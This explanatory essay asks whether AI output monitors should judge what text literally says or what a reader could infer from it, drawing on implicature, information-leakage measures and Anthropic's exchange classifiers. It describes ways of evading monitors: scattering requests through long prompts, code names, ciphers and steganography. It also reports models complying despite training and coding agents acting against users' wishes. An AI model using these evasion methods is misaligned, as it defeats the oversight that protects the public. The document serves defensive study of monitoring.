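# Should AI output monitors judge what a reader could infer or what the text literally says?

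## What does an output monitor judge, and where can meaning lie outside the words?

An output monitor is a program that reads what an AI model writes and then passes, flags or blocks it. The monitor is usually a language model or a smaller classifier that sorts text into categories such as harmful and acceptable. Companies run monitors because models trained to refuse dangerous requests sometimes comply anyway, and a separate check can catch some of those failures. A monitor needs a rule for what counts as a bad output. The rule can be based on the words alone or on what somebody could learn from them, and these two approaches often give different results.

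gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that OpenAI offers to other developers, is a simple example of a monitor. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, it takes a written policy and the content to classify, and returns a decision with the reasoning behind it. The developer chooses whether that content is a user's message, a model's answer or an entire chat, and this choice determines much of what the monitor can detect.

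### What a monitor receives and what it decides

Some monitors work while the model is still writing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It checks an answer in batches of tokens (the word fragments a model produces one after another), so it can act before the answer is complete. Other monitors wait for the reply. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method at Anthropic called self-assessment, in which a short instruction after each reply has Claude assess the conversation so far. Claude reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should look at it, and whether Claude refused, with one sentence of explanation. OpenAI also checks whole sessions after they end. Tarre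 (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reported that the monitor for the company's own coding agents reviews their tool use and reasoning and sends suspicious cases to human reviewers.

The narrowest input is the answer alone. Anthropic's earlier system used separate classifiers for the user's prompt and the model's answer, and the answer classifier never received the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which judges an answer together with the conversation that produced it, because some answers look benign in isolation. A monitor can also receive the reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its answer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post on the safeguards for the GPT-6 Astra model, describes classifiers that check both reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour. For that model, OpenAI also worked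 on safeguards that draw on multiple conversations, and it gave its monitors more context for users it rates as high-risk.

Blocking is only one possible outcome. When the first classifier in Anthropic's newer system flags an exchange, the system sends it to a second classifier that is more accurate but uses more compute. The user notices nothing unless the second classifier flags it too. When OpenAI's misalignment monitor pauses a task, ChatGPT may ask the user to review the action before it continues. OpenAI expects some false positives, meaning acceptable outputs that a monitor flags or blocks, and warns that the checks may interrupt legitimate work, even work with no obvious link to cybersecurity.

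The choice of standard depends partly on how drastic the outcome is. A guess about what a reader might conclude is a fair reason to send a conversation to a human reviewer, but a weaker reason to cut off an answer. Zhang and colleagues found that self-assessment on the model Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Because they used another model's verdicts as the reference, these figures measure agreement between two monitors and do not show how often both miss the same thing.

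### Two standards and the range between them

Under the literal standard, a monitor judges an output by what its words mean when read alone. Under the inference standard, it judges the output by what a specified reader could conclude from the output and its context. The reader is the recipient of the output, which may be a person, another model, or the same model at a later step. The context is everything else the reader has, including earlier messages, background knowledge, other documents and sometimes the key to a code. For example, the message "the usual place, at six" doesn't name a place, but a friend who meets the writer at the same café every week can tell where to go.

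Developers already encounter serious cases in which what a text literally says differs from what a reader could infer. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, for example, includes high-severity scenarios in which the risk comes from the broader context rather than an explicit request.

Judging what a text literally says and judging what a reader could infer are two ends of a range, because readers always bring other knowledge to the words. Grice (1975) illustrates this in *Logic and Conversation* with the sentence "He is in the grip of a vice". Someone who knows English but not the circumstances can tell that some male person or animal either cannot shake off a bad trait or has part of his body stuck in a tool. They need facts from outside the sentence to know which meaning is intended, who "he" is, and what time the sentence refers to. Even a literal reading therefore assumes a language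 and some common knowledge, and a monitor that checks the previous message to find out who "he" is has already moved partway toward judging what a reader could infer.

Some kinds of talk leave more of the meaning outside the words than others. In *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, Cheng and Cotterell (2026) use Wittgenstein's example of a builder who shouts "Slab!" to get a workmate to bring one. They prove an upper limit on how often any system that has only the utterance can recover what the speaker intended. Knowing the context would remove part of the remaining uncertainty, and a system without the context cannot remove that part, however much text it has trained on. The rest would remain even with full knowledge of the situation. Their model assumes that speaker and listener share the same context, but an output monitor is a third party and may not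 have it.

### Saying and implying

Grice wanted to separate what a speaker says from what the speaker implies, and his best-known example is a reference letter. A tutor writes for a pupil applying for a philosophy job. He praises the pupil's English, notes that he came to tutorials regularly, and writes nothing else. The letter contains nothing unkind, but the committee will infer that the pupil is no good at philosophy.

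Grice explained how the committee infers the tutor's low opinion of the pupil from his letter. People in conversation expect one another to contribute what the purpose of the exchange requires, which Grice called the Cooperative Principle. The tutor knows the pupil's work and knows that the committee wants to hear about it. He wrote back, so he is not refusing to help. The committee members can explain why a tutor who wants to help would say so little only if they suppose that he thinks poorly of the pupil and would rather not write it down. Grice called such an implied message an implicature. In *Conversational Implicatures (and How to Spot Them)*, Blome-Tillmann argues that the evidence for an implicature is the fact that someone made the utterance in that context. A monitor that has only the sentence, without its context, lacks that evidence.

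An implicature can also be false when every word of the sentence is true. The pupil's English may be excellent and the implied verdict on their philosophy unfair. Unlike a sentence's literal meaning, an implicature can be cancelled without self-contradiction. The tutor could do this by adding that a second letter covers the pupil's superb philosophical work.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* describes a further difficulty, which is that reasoning from what a speaker left unsaid yields far more conclusions than people draw. Someone who hears "some athletes smoke" usually gathers that not all of them do, supposedly because a speaker who could have made the stronger claim would have made it. By the same reasoning, the hearer should gather that "several athletes smoke" is false, but hardly anyone draws that conclusion. A monitor that applied this reasoning mechanically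 would block outputs for implications that no reader would find in them, so a standard based on what readers could infer needs evidence about readers as well as a plausible chain of argument.

### Four ways to learn more than the words mean

The meaning of a reply can depend on the rest of the conversation. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she answers that she has to work. He learns that she is not going. If he had asked what she was doing that day, he would have learned from the same answer that she was going to work, but nothing about the party. Barb's reply alone does not show which of these he learned.

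Compositional leakage occurs when several pieces of information together disclose a sensitive conclusion that none of them reveals alone. Suppose an office assistant program tells Maria on Monday that someone has booked the meeting room for Friday at four, on Tuesday that eleven of her colleagues are busy at that hour, and on Wednesday that a bakery will deliver a cake on Friday afternoon. Friday is her birthday, so the three messages together leave little doubt that there will be a surprise party, though no single message gives it away.

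True statements can mislead. Grice imagined a report that X went into a house yesterday and found a tortoise inside the front door. Listeners would assume that the house belonged to someone else and be surprised to learn later that X lives there, even though everything in the report was true.

A shared code can carry hidden content. Grice described a speaker who is deliberately obscure in front of a child, hoping that the other adult will understand and the child will not. The adult can work out the meaning from general knowledge and quick thinking, but these don't help an outsider with a code agreed on beforehand. If two parents have agreed that "the library" means the ice-cream shop, anyone else who hears them suggest a trip to the library will take the words literally. Steganography, which hides a message inside ordinary-looking text, is a more elaborate form of shared code.

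A monitor would need different information in each of these cases. Alan's question is enough to interpret Barb's answer, and a record of the week's messages would reveal the party. In the tortoise case, even the whole conversation may not help, because the monitor doesn't know who owns the house. In the library case, it lacks a key that the parents have good reason to keep secret.

### Intention, meaning and inference

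People often confuse what a writer intended, what the words mean and what a reader could conclude. Bianchi (2013), in *Writing Letters in the Age of Grice*, separates them with variations on the reference letter, adapted from the philosopher Jennifer Saul. In one, a professor believes that Felix, who is good at both philosophy and typing, is applying for a typing job. The professor writes that Felix types well and attended tutorials regularly. But Felix has applied for a philosophy job, and the committee concludes that he is a poor philosopher. The professor neither intended nor believes that conclusion, and the words do not mean it.

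A reader can also miss a meaning the writer intended. Fred really is a poor philosopher, and his referee praises his typing as a veiled warning, unaware that the letter will go to an employer who wants a typist. The employer takes it as a plain recommendation. In another case, a letter credits Wesley with an encyclopaedic knowledge of illegal pharmaceuticals. A committee that reads too quickly remembers only the encyclopaedic knowledge and hires him. The inference standard is based on what a reader *could* conclude because a careful reader could have drawn the intended conclusion, even though this committee did not.

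Philosophers disagree about whether the Felix committee has found an implicature. Bianchi argues that it has not, because implicatures are part of what a speaker means. Others, including Marina Sbisà, hold that a text can license an implicature its author never had in mind. The dispute matters for deciding whom to blame, but much less for monitoring meant to keep a secret. An output that lets a reader work out a password reveals it, whether or not anyone intended that.

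The inference standard concerns only the reader's conclusion. Current monitors often judge intention instead. OpenAI's monitor for coding agents looks for actions that conflict with what the user wanted, and self-assessment looks for potentially harmful requests. A monitor can do either task correctly and still miss a disclosure, because a user with innocent intentions can receive a text that reveals something they should not know.

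Felix's letter also shows why the standard needs a named reader. An employer looking for a typist and a philosophy committee could read the same letter and reach opposite verdicts on him. What the reader knows about the writer also matters. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) had language models build structures from the instructions of two fictional speakers. Pragmatic Pia leaves out a colour or a number of blocks only when the previous step supplies it. Literal Lisa leaves such details out carelessly, and in eight of her twelve incomplete instructions the natural inference was not a safe guide to what she wanted. A builder told to put "a yellow stack" next to a stack of three green blocks can infer the height if the instruction comes from Pia, but can't be sure of it if the instruction comes from Lisa. The details each speaker did specify were reliable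 throughout, which is an advantage of the literal standard.

The inference standard is meaningless unless it specifies a reader. Given a suitable private code, a reader could extract any message from any text, so a monitor that allowed for every possible reader would have to block everything. If the monitor instead assumed a reader who already knew the secret, it would block nothing, because even the bluntest disclosure would tell that reader nothing new. The standard therefore has to specify what information the reader already has and how much skill and effort they will bring. For Felix's letter, a sufficient description would be "a philosophy committee that knows which job he applied for and reads with ordinary care."

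## How can "what a reader could infer" be measured?

Researchers usually measure what a reader could infer from a text by comparing the reader's predictions before and after reading it. For example, if a colleague can guess the day of Maria's party no better after reading a message than before, the colleague has learned nothing about the day from it. There are several formulas for this comparison, which differ in their assumptions about the reader and in how they score predictions.

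### Why Shannon's measure doesn't fit

The oldest of these measures, mutual information, comes from the information theory that Claude Shannon published in the 1940s. It is based on entropy, which measures uncertainty. A secret that is equally likely to be yes or no has one bit of entropy, and a secret with eight equally likely values has three. The mutual information between a text and a secret is how much the text reduces the secret's entropy, averaged over all the texts that might have appeared.

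Mutual information doesn't account for how hard the reader would have to work. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. RSA encryption is a starker example. Anyone may know the key that scrambles an RSA message, but only the recipient has the key that unscrambles it. With unlimited computation, anyone could work out either the original or the encrypted text from the other. The two therefore have the same mutual information with anything a reader might want to predict, yet a person who sees only the encrypted version learns practically nothing.

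Some ciphers remove the information by scrambling the message with a random key that is as long as the message and never reused. Even a reader with unlimited computing power then learns nothing about the message. But most encryption uses much shorter keys, so such a reader could still recover it. A monitor that relied on mutual information would therefore give the same score to a dangerous answer in plain English and to an encrypted copy of it, although an ordinary reader without the key could use only the plain one.

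Mutual information can also rank two leaks in the wrong order. Applied to a random 64-bit password, an example from *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) compares two faulty systems. One reveals the whole password one time in eight and almost nothing otherwise, while the other always reveals the first nine bits. The mutual information is about 8.2 bits for the first system and 9 bits for the second, so the second looks worse. But an attacker who sees the first system's output has at least a one-in-eight chance of guessing the password, compared with about one in 36 quadrillion for the second.

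### Usable information

Xu and colleagues kept the idea of a reduction in uncertainty but limited what the reader can do. They begin with a class of readers, $V$, which is a set of prediction methods. Each method takes a text, or a blank in place of a text, and gives a probability to every possible answer. Its score is the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true answer. In bits, a reader who gave the true answer a probability of one half loses 1, a reader who gave it one quarter loses 2, and a reader who was certain of it loses nothing. Usable information is the drop in the best achievable loss:

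$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_V(Y \mid X)$$

Here $X$ is the text, $Y$ is the answer the reader wants and $\varnothing$ is the blank. $H_V(Y \mid \varnothing)$ is the lowest average loss that any method in $V$ can reach without the text, and $H_V(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest it can reach with the text. Written out, the second quantity is

$$H_V(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right]$$

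where $f$ is one prediction method, $f[x](y)$ is the probability it gives to the true answer $y$ after reading the text $x$, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over cases, and $\inf$ selects the best method in the class.

Suppose a message discloses whether two companies will merge, and both outcomes are equally likely. Without the message, a reader's best prediction gives each outcome a probability of one half, for a loss of one bit. If the message is in plain English and the readers know English, the loss falls to zero, so the message contains one bit of usable information. Now suppose the sender encodes the message with ROT13, a simple cipher that shifts each letter thirteen places in the alphabet. The mutual information is still one bit, but the usable information is one bit only for readers who can undo the cipher. For other readers, the loss remains at one bit and the usable information is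 zero.

If $V$ contains every possible method, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information, so mutual information is the special case of a reader with unlimited powers. In Shannon's theory, processing a text cannot add information to it, but processing can increase usable information. Decrypting a text does this, and so does translating it. A Finnish message has little usable information for a reader who knows only English, and much more once it is translated.

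Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021) estimated this quantity in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*. They trained one copy of a language model on texts with their answers and another on the answers with blank texts, then compared the two copies' losses on examples that neither had seen. The estimate assumes that new examples resemble the training examples, which is a strong assumption for a monitor whose users keep finding new things to ask.

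### Scoring decisions instead of probabilities

Log loss requires a reader to state probabilities, and comparisons of different language models' probabilities are unreliable because they are sensitive to differences in style. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, therefore let the designer choose any score. Their version is

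$$I^u_V(Z \to Y \mid X) = U^u_V(Y \mid X, Z) - U^u_V(Y \mid X)$$

$Z$ now stands for the text under examination, and $X$ for what the reader has anyway, such as the question. The function $u$ scores each response based on the true answer $Y$. $U^u_V$ is the highest average score that any reader in $V$ can reach, with or without $Z$. If the score is accuracy, the result is a gain in percentage points. For instance, a text in French gives no gain to readers who understand only English, however much information it contains. If the score is the logarithm of the probability given to the true answer, the formula becomes the one Xu and colleagues proposed. Anwar and colleagues use their version to define the steganographic gap, which compares a text's value to its intended recipient with its value to a similar reader who lacks the code.

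One way to measure what a reader could infer is to test how accurately a second model can match a text to the secret behind it. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave language models a secret word and asked them to write a short story without mentioning it or hinting at it. The word appeared in none of the stories, so a monitor that searched for it would have passed them all. A second model then saw two stories written with different secret words and had to choose the one that belonged to a given word. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly for 86.7% of the pairs written by DeepSeek V3.2, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

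Accuracy can miss a change in the reader's confidence. A reader choosing among four options might think the right one most likely both before and after reading a text, but raise its probability from 0.3 to 0.9. They would pick the same option both times, so the gain in accuracy would be zero. Missing this change may be acceptable if the reader has to act on a best guess anyway, but not if they would act only when nearly certain.

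### Belief in a forbidden answer

Averages over many texts help a company decide whether to release a system, but a monitor has to judge each output individually. Ethayarajh and colleagues' version of usable information for single texts compares the log-probability of the true answer with and without the text. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (Soares, Alvim and Fernandes, 2025) uses an older example to show that measuring the change in a reader's overall uncertainty after a single output can give absurd results. A secret code is 00 with probability 7/8, 10 with probability 1/16 or 11 with probability 1/16. A program prints "a" if the code is 00 and "b" otherwise. A reader who sees "b" learns that the code begins with 1. But the two remaining codes are equally likely, so the reader's uncertainty, measured as entropy, rises from 0.67 bits to 1 bit and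 the apparent leakage is negative.

The problem disappears if the measure follows the reader's belief in the true code. If the code is 10, that belief rose from 1/16 to 1/2. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, build their measure on a belief of this kind. They assume that there is a question whose correct answer the reader should not obtain, and define impermissible information leakage as

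$$\text{IIL} = p_1 \log \frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

where $p_0$ is the reader's belief in the forbidden answer before the interaction and $p_1$ is the belief afterwards. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

The logarithm alone would measure how many times more likely the answer now seems. Glukhov and colleagues multiply it by the final belief because a large ratio can be harmless. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, but the reader ends up fairly sure of the answer only in the first case. The formula gives 0.9 × ln 9 ≈ 1.98 nats for the first case and 0.009 × ln 9 ≈ 0.02 nats for the second. The table applies it to three other cases.

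| Belief before | Belief after | Ratio | Rise | Leakage (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 | 0.8 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 9 | 0.008 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.125 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 11 | 0.1 | 0.26 |

In three of the rows the reader ends with the same belief, 0.9, but the leakage ranges from 1.98 to 0.11 because the formula measures what the output added. A reader who started at 0.8 learned little from the output. A monitor that used only the final belief would count what the reader already knew as leakage.

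If a question has several forbidden answers, Glukhov and colleagues add up the terms for all of them. They leave out permissible answers, which is the main difference between their measure and mutual information. Suppose an assistant must not reveal which of four candidates will get a job, and the reader gives each a probability of one quarter. An output that makes the reader certain of the wrong candidate removes all of their uncertainty, so a measure of uncertainty would record two bits of leakage. But the secret is safe, and impermissible information leakage is zero. This is the right result for someone guarding a secret, but an honesty monitor would need another measure because this one doesn't count misleading the reader as harm.

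The formula also requires someone to know the forbidden answer. Glukhov and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with known answers, but a monitor in daily use will often have no answer key. It could instead measure how confident a reader becomes, but another example from Soares and colleagues shows why this is a poor substitute. A health database reports whether it contains a case of some disease, and it gives the wrong answer a third of the time to protect patients. The correct answer is no, but the database happens to answer yes. A reader who began with even odds is now two-thirds confident of yes and will guess wrongly. Engineers then add a second step that sometimes changes yes to no, and it does so here. A reader who sees the new output is less confident, at five-ninths, but will now guess no, which is correct.

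### Four choices before there is a number

Before a monitor can calculate a text's leakage score, its designer must specify the class of readers, what those readers already know, the question they want answered, and the threshold above which the monitor acts. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (2026) describes a privacy framework, Pufferfish, that requires similar choices. Its users must specify the statements to protect (such as "Bob has cancer"), the prior beliefs an attacker may hold, and a limit on leakage called the privacy budget. They don't specify a class of readers, because Pufferfish assumes an attacker who can carry out any calculation.

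The choice of reader can change the result considerably. Claude Opus 4.6 matched DeepSeek's stories to their secrets 86.7% of the time, as described above, but DeepSeek did so only 77.6% of the time. Testing the stories on DeepSeek alone would have underestimated what a better reader could find in them. However, the stronger reader doesn't always gain more. Anwar and colleagues gave two models reasoning traces that the larger one had written. When the traces were mostly in plain language, the smaller model's accuracy improved more than the larger model's, because the smaller model had done worse without them.

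The definitions of usable information all refer to the best reader in a class, but the reader someone tests may not be the best. Anwar and colleagues approximated the best reader by prompting a model, and they warn that this can underestimate what the model is able to do. A low score therefore shows only that one reader with one set of instructions found little, and the best reader might find more.

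What a reader can infer depends as much on prior knowledge as on skill. Holtzman and West also told the writers to avoid any theme or image connected with the secret word. When its secret word was "patience", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about a man who smashes plates and speeds down a highway. With this instruction, the guesser chose the right story for only 25% of the pairs, well below the 50% expected by chance. But a guesser who knew the writer was avoiding the word could reverse every choice and be right 75% of the time. Because a provider can't know what each user believes, Glukhov and colleagues define safety over a set of possible prior beliefs and consider the worst of them.

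The result also depends on the question. In the two-story test, Llama 4's stories revealed slightly more than Claude Opus 4.6's, with scores of 79.3% and 78.1%. But when Holtzman and West asked each model to name the secret word from its own story within twenty guesses, Opus succeeded in 14 of 30 trials and Llama in 8. Anwar and colleagues found a larger contrast when they encoded reasoning traces with ROT13, which changes letters but leaves digits alone. Models that read the encoded traces could still use the numbers to answer the original questions, but they had much more trouble telling whether a trace contained a remark about being tested.

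A designer who doesn't know which question the reader wants to answer can guard against every possible question at once. Issa and colleagues propose a measure called maximal leakage, the logarithm of the largest factor by which an output can raise the chance of guessing the answer to any question about the secret data. If maximal leakage is two bits, no chance rises more than fourfold on average over the possible outputs, so a one-in-a-thousand chance rises to at most four in a thousand. The standard is demanding because it also counts questions that nobody would mind a reader answering. Issa and colleagues also assume a designer who will tolerate a complete disclosure if it is rare enough, but the output a monitor is checking may be one of those rare disclosures.

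A threshold makes sense only for a particular measure. *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents* (Das, Sandler and Fioretto, 2025) counts an adversary as successful when its belief in some value of a private attribute has risen by at least a set amount. If that amount were 0.1, the last two rows of the table would both count. A threshold of 0.2 nats of impermissible information leakage would flag the reader who went from 0.01 to 0.11 but not the one who went from 0.8 to 0.9. None of these papers says which threshold is right, and mathematics probably can't settle it, because the answer depends on how bad the disclosure would be and how drastic the monitor's response is.

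### One sentence and three readers

Das and colleagues distinguish explicit leakage, in which a response states the protected fact, from implicit leakage, in which the dialogue gives enough clues for an outside reader to predict that fact with high confidence. In one of their examples of implicit leakage, an assistant mentions repeated psychotherapy sessions and a prescription for sertraline, an antidepressant. A simpler variant shows how all four choices work together. An assistant at a pharmacy writes, "His sertraline is ready to collect." The question is whether the customer has depression, and the designer has set the threshold at 0.5 nats. The probabilities below are invented.

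After reading the message, a neighbour who has never heard of sertraline raises their estimate of the chance that the customer is depressed from 10% to 12%, because the customer is evidently taking some drug. The leakage is 0.12 × ln 1.2, or about 0.02 nats, and the monitor passes the message. A nurse who recognises the drug also starts at 10%, but rises only to 70% because doctors prescribe sertraline for other conditions too. The leakage is 0.7 × ln 7, or about 1.36 nats, and the monitor blocks the message. The customer's doctor, who made the diagnosis, is at 99% before and after, so the leakage is zero and the monitor passes the message.

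A literal monitor would give the same verdict for all three, and would probably pass the message because it names no illness. The inference standard gives the better answer for the nurse, provided the designer has described the reader correctly. If the neighbour looks up the drug on a phone, they will be about as confident as the nurse, and a monitor set up for a reader without a phone would wrongly pass the message.

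## How much does a monitor miss when it reads an answer without the conversation?

The conversation is easier for a monitor to get than anything else a reader may know besides the answer, because the company running the model already has it. Anthropic has tested how much difference the conversation makes by paying people to attack its safeguards.

### How an exchange classifier works

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the pair of classifiers that Anthropic later replaced. The input classifier could block a prompt before the model replied. The output classifier estimated after every token how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and the system cut the answer off if the estimate passed a threshold.

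Some answers make no sense without the prompt, so Sharma and colleagues trained the input classifier to block requests that set up a code. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could still get past the input classifier by scattering a harmful request in pieces through a long, otherwise harmless prompt, and past the output classifier by having the model use innocent names for sensitive things. The parents who call the ice-cream shop "the library" agreed on their code in private, but a user who wants a model to write in code usually has to explain the code in the conversation, so a monitor that reads the conversation also sees the explanation.

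An exchange classifier first assesses the prompt alone, as the old input classifier did. Once the model starts writing, the classifier assesses each new batch of tokens together with the prompt and the answer so far. The system stores its processing of the earlier text, so it doesn't have to reprocess it for each batch. Anthropic's engineers needed no special training method because their existing input classifier also worked well when they gave it the answer. An exchange classifier still reads only one conversation, so it cannot connect questions that a user spreads over several sessions.

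Disguising an answer usually makes it worse. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two such attacks on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. Neither attack used a code that a reader would need the prompt to decode, and a monitor can detect many disguises from the answer alone, so it is unclear how many attacks on the old system succeeded because the output classifier lacked the prompt.

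### Thirteen failures against two

Anthropic paid red-teamers to attack the system and gave them eight questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It counted a high-risk failure when one method of attack got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The old pair of classifiers had 13 such failures in 695,000 queries, or about 1.9 per 100,000. The exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000, or about 0.9 per 100,000, and used about 50% more computation.

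Fifteen failures are too few to settle the matter. The exchange classifier received 24.5% of all the queries, so if the two systems were equally easy to break, it should have had about 3.7 of the 15 failures. The probability that it would have two or fewer by luck is

$$P(X \le 2) = \sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{15}{k}\,0.245^{k}\,0.755^{15-k} \approx 0.25$$

Two equally good systems would therefore produce a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier about one time in four. Even this figure overstates the evidence for the exchange classifier, because it treats every query as an independent attempt. Red-teamers learn from earlier queries, and one skilled person can account for several failures.

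The time attackers needed gives some further support. Four attacks on the old system got answers to all eight questions, and the red-teamers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. Only one attack did this against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. But that is a single case, and the times are self-reported. A later Anthropic system that also judged exchanges had high-risk failures after 33 hours on average, so much of the 100 hours may be due to chance.

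The exchange classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, was also larger than the old output classifier. Sharma and colleagues had tested classifiers of five sizes and found that larger ones resisted attacks better, so size could explain part of the improvement. The two systems also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because the earlier work suggested that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. A cleaner test would run one classifier on the same answers with and without the prompts.

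The mechanism therefore supports the exchange classifier more strongly than the count does. If a prompt explains the code an answer is written in, a monitor that sees only the answer can't read it, however large the monitor is. The experiment doesn't show how often attackers use such codes.

### Making context cheap

Anthropic reduced the computation needed with its two-stage check. The first classifier can raise many false alarms because its flags do not lead straight to a refusal. In the first version, about 10% of traffic reached the second classifier, and the first classifier, about a third of the second's size, accounted for 77% of the total computation. The system needed less than a fifth of the computation of the single exchange classifier. Most of that saving came from a newer, more efficient second classifier, which alone cut computation to a third.

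The next version replaced the first classifier with a linear probe. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations at each token. A probe multiplies these numbers by fixed weights and adds up the results to get a score for harm. The guarded model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one openly available model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The activations at each token also depend on all the text before it, so a probe takes the conversation into account without a second model having to read it.

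Training a probe to judge unfinished answers is harder. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. The training labels apply to whole exchanges, so ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate of harm throughout the shared paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this with a weighted loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t \, \ell\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

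Here $\bar z_t$ is the probe's score averaged over the latest 16 tokens, $\sigma$ turns it into a probability, and $y$ is the label of the whole exchange. The function $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong prediction, and $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights are. Tokens with high harm scores get most of the weight, so the probe can give the harmless opening a low score with little penalty, but a confidently high score anywhere in a harmless answer brings a large one.

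In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. The table compares the four systems and shows their computation as a percentage of what the old pair needed.

| System | High-risk failures | Red-team queries | Failures per 100,000 | Computation | Refusals in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 100% | 0.073% |
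| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe with second classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, the final system adds only about 1% to computation. Its flag rate was 0.05%, and the old pair of classifiers in this comparison refused only 0.073%. The 0.05% is often compared instead with the 0.38% of extra refusals that Sharma and colleagues reported. The single exchange classifier refused about half as much as the old pair while failing less often, which suggests that context also helps a monitor recognise harmless answers. However, Anthropic measured these rates at different times and on different models.

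The three systems that judged exchanges had a combined 8 failures in 993,000 queries. By the same calculation as before, the probability that they would do this well against the old pair by luck is about 0.045. This is better evidence than the first comparison alone, but the later tests used newer classifiers, some new questions and different rewards. Bounty programmes also miss some attacks. Experts outside the programme broke the two-stage cascade on all the questions, though they needed automated tools and considerable effort.

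### The conversation cannot replace the answer

Even with the conversation available, a monitor needs to read the response, because the prompt alone is a poor guide to whether the model complied with a malicious request. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, tested this with about 6,000 prompts and seven small open models, which gave 41,944 pairs of prompt and response. Each prompt was already labelled benign or malicious in its source dataset, and another model judged whether each response complied with a malicious request. The two labels agreed for only 50.46% of the pairs, hardly better than chance.

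That figure exaggerates the problem. Of the 3,178 prompts with a malicious label, only 520 came from a collection of plainly harmful instructions. The others were prompt injections, which try to make a model ignore its instructions but need not ask for anything dangerous. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from two different meanings of "malicious". Most of the rest is expected, since models often refuse harmful requests. Only 3.66% of the responses were harmful, so a monitor that passed everything would have agreed with the response labels more than 96% of the time.

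Comparing the seven models avoids the trouble with labels. At least one model gave a harmful response to 509 of the prompts, exactly one did for 159, and all seven did for only 18. A monitor that sees only the prompt must give the same verdict whichever model answers, so it will misjudge some of the responses.

Mishra and colleagues also measured precision, the share of flagged responses that really are harmful. They trained five classifiers on prompts with responses, then tested them with and without the responses. For four of the classifiers, precision was 46–49% with the prompt alone and 58–64% with the response added. The fifth, Llama Guard, rose from 7% to 75%. These gains probably overstate the value of the response, because none of the classifiers had been trained on prompts alone. All the conversations were also only a single turn long.

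A monitor can get most of this benefit before the answer is complete. With only the first 30% of a response, the classifiers reached about 85–95% of the score they got with the full response, on a measure that combines precision with the share of harmful responses caught. This supports checking answers batch by batch, although an attacker who knew when the checks took place could delay the harmful part.

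Giving a monitor both the prompt and the answer doesn't guarantee that it will use both. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a monitor from Astroware AI that received both but had learned to judge mostly the prompt. In its training data, 97.8% of the unsafe answers were unsafe from the first token, so training rarely required it to wait for evidence in the answer. The developers tested it on 332 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt, but one was safe throughout and the other became harmful partway through. The monitor flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of the pairs, both answers in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe answer, though a monitor that read the answers and sometimes misjudged them would be expected to do so in some pairs. On the harmful answers, its first alarm typically came 40 tokens before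 the harm began.

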